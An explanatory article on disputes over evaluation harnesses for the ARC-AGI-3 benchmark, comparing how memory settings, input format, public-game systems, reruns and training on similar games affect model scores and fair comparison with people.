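The dispute over harnesses began in July, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model then had its past actions and brief notes, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

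OpenAI changed both settings in its own harness, which kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary (OpenAI calls this compaction) instead of just deleting them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so each setting's contribution is unclear. Even with both changes, the model scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

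ARC Prize used a plain harness that gave every model the same prompt and no extra tools. It argues in its technical report that a benchmark of general intelligence should measure how a system handles a problem nobody prepared it for, and that a specially designed harness also measures the intelligence of its designers. Using the same harness for every model also makes the models easier to compare with one another.

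The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in his reply to OpenAI, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies' models could make comparisons unequal, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

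The Provider Adapter is the better choice for a comparison with people because it lets a model keep its earlier reasoning, just as people remember what they were thinking a move ago. A model without that reasoning has a handicap that the human players did not have. Keeping it can matter more than how much the model reasons. TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best Standard result.

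The Standard harness can support a different claim, about how well a model chooses what to write down when it will have only its notes. It is less neutral between models than it seems, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when that reasoning disappears. Gemini 4 Argon's scores differ by 48 points between the two harnesses, and Claude Fable 5.2's differ by about 17. Claude Fable 5.2 also ranks above GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness but below it on the other.

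Outsiders can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. They can see that a model adapted, but not fully how, which makes it harder to check whether the model learned the rules or found a shortcut.

Even with the same memory, people and models would still play under different conditions. People saw pictures while the models received text, although ARC Prize describes the information given to both as identical. In Han and colleagues' experiment, this difference in format affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the official setup more than OpenAI's two settings did.

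Reports have often compared scores obtained under different conditions. The Decoder compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3%, from the public games, with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, from the harder semi-private ones. TNW corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harness had changed. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

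### Systems built for the public games

Scores on the 25 public games are much weaker evidence, because developers can study those games before the test. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human solutions. ARC Prize does not put public-game scores on its official leaderboard.

More elaborate systems also do far better on these games than the official tests suggest. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues present Schema, a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. Schema scored 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 13% for that model in the official setup, and 99% with two Claude models.

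Part of that result comes from reruns. Whenever the score on a game was below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a different model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, whereas people had only one attempt. The reruns can't account for most of an 82-point improvement unless the first runs were very poor, but a fair comparison with people would use only the first runs.

The evidence on whether such harnesses work on new games is more mixed than ARC Prize suggests. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of tr87 from 0% to 97.1%, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concludes in its technical report that performance on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But tr87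 was not one of the three games used to build the harnesses, so the Duke harness did help with at least one new game.

Later competition entries suggest that general tools carry over better than hand-made tricks. ARC Prize describes Tufa Labs' "The Duck", which won a mid-year prize, as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs found that specially made tools hurt The Duck's performance, and attributed its gains to better models and to letting the model see the board as an image. The third-placed entry included a system for proposing and comparing several moves, but its best run had that system switched off. Its author found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score.

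Keeping the games private prevents developers from preparing for a particular game, but not from training a model on thousands of similar ones. The technical report gives an example from the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, in which Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles although the prompt never mentioned colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training. It considers training on so many similar games a form of overfitting, but no one can tell from a score how much of this training a model has had.

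GPT-6 Astra's result therefore shows how few moves the model needs on a new game of this type, but not how much related practice made that possible. The same question applies, on a smaller scale, to people's experience with video games. Researchers could test the effect of practice on both by designing games that break the format's conventions, for example by changing what the controls do halfway through a level, and comparing how many extra actions people and models need. Such a change would also test how quickly each player abandons a rule that has stopped working, which the present games do not test.
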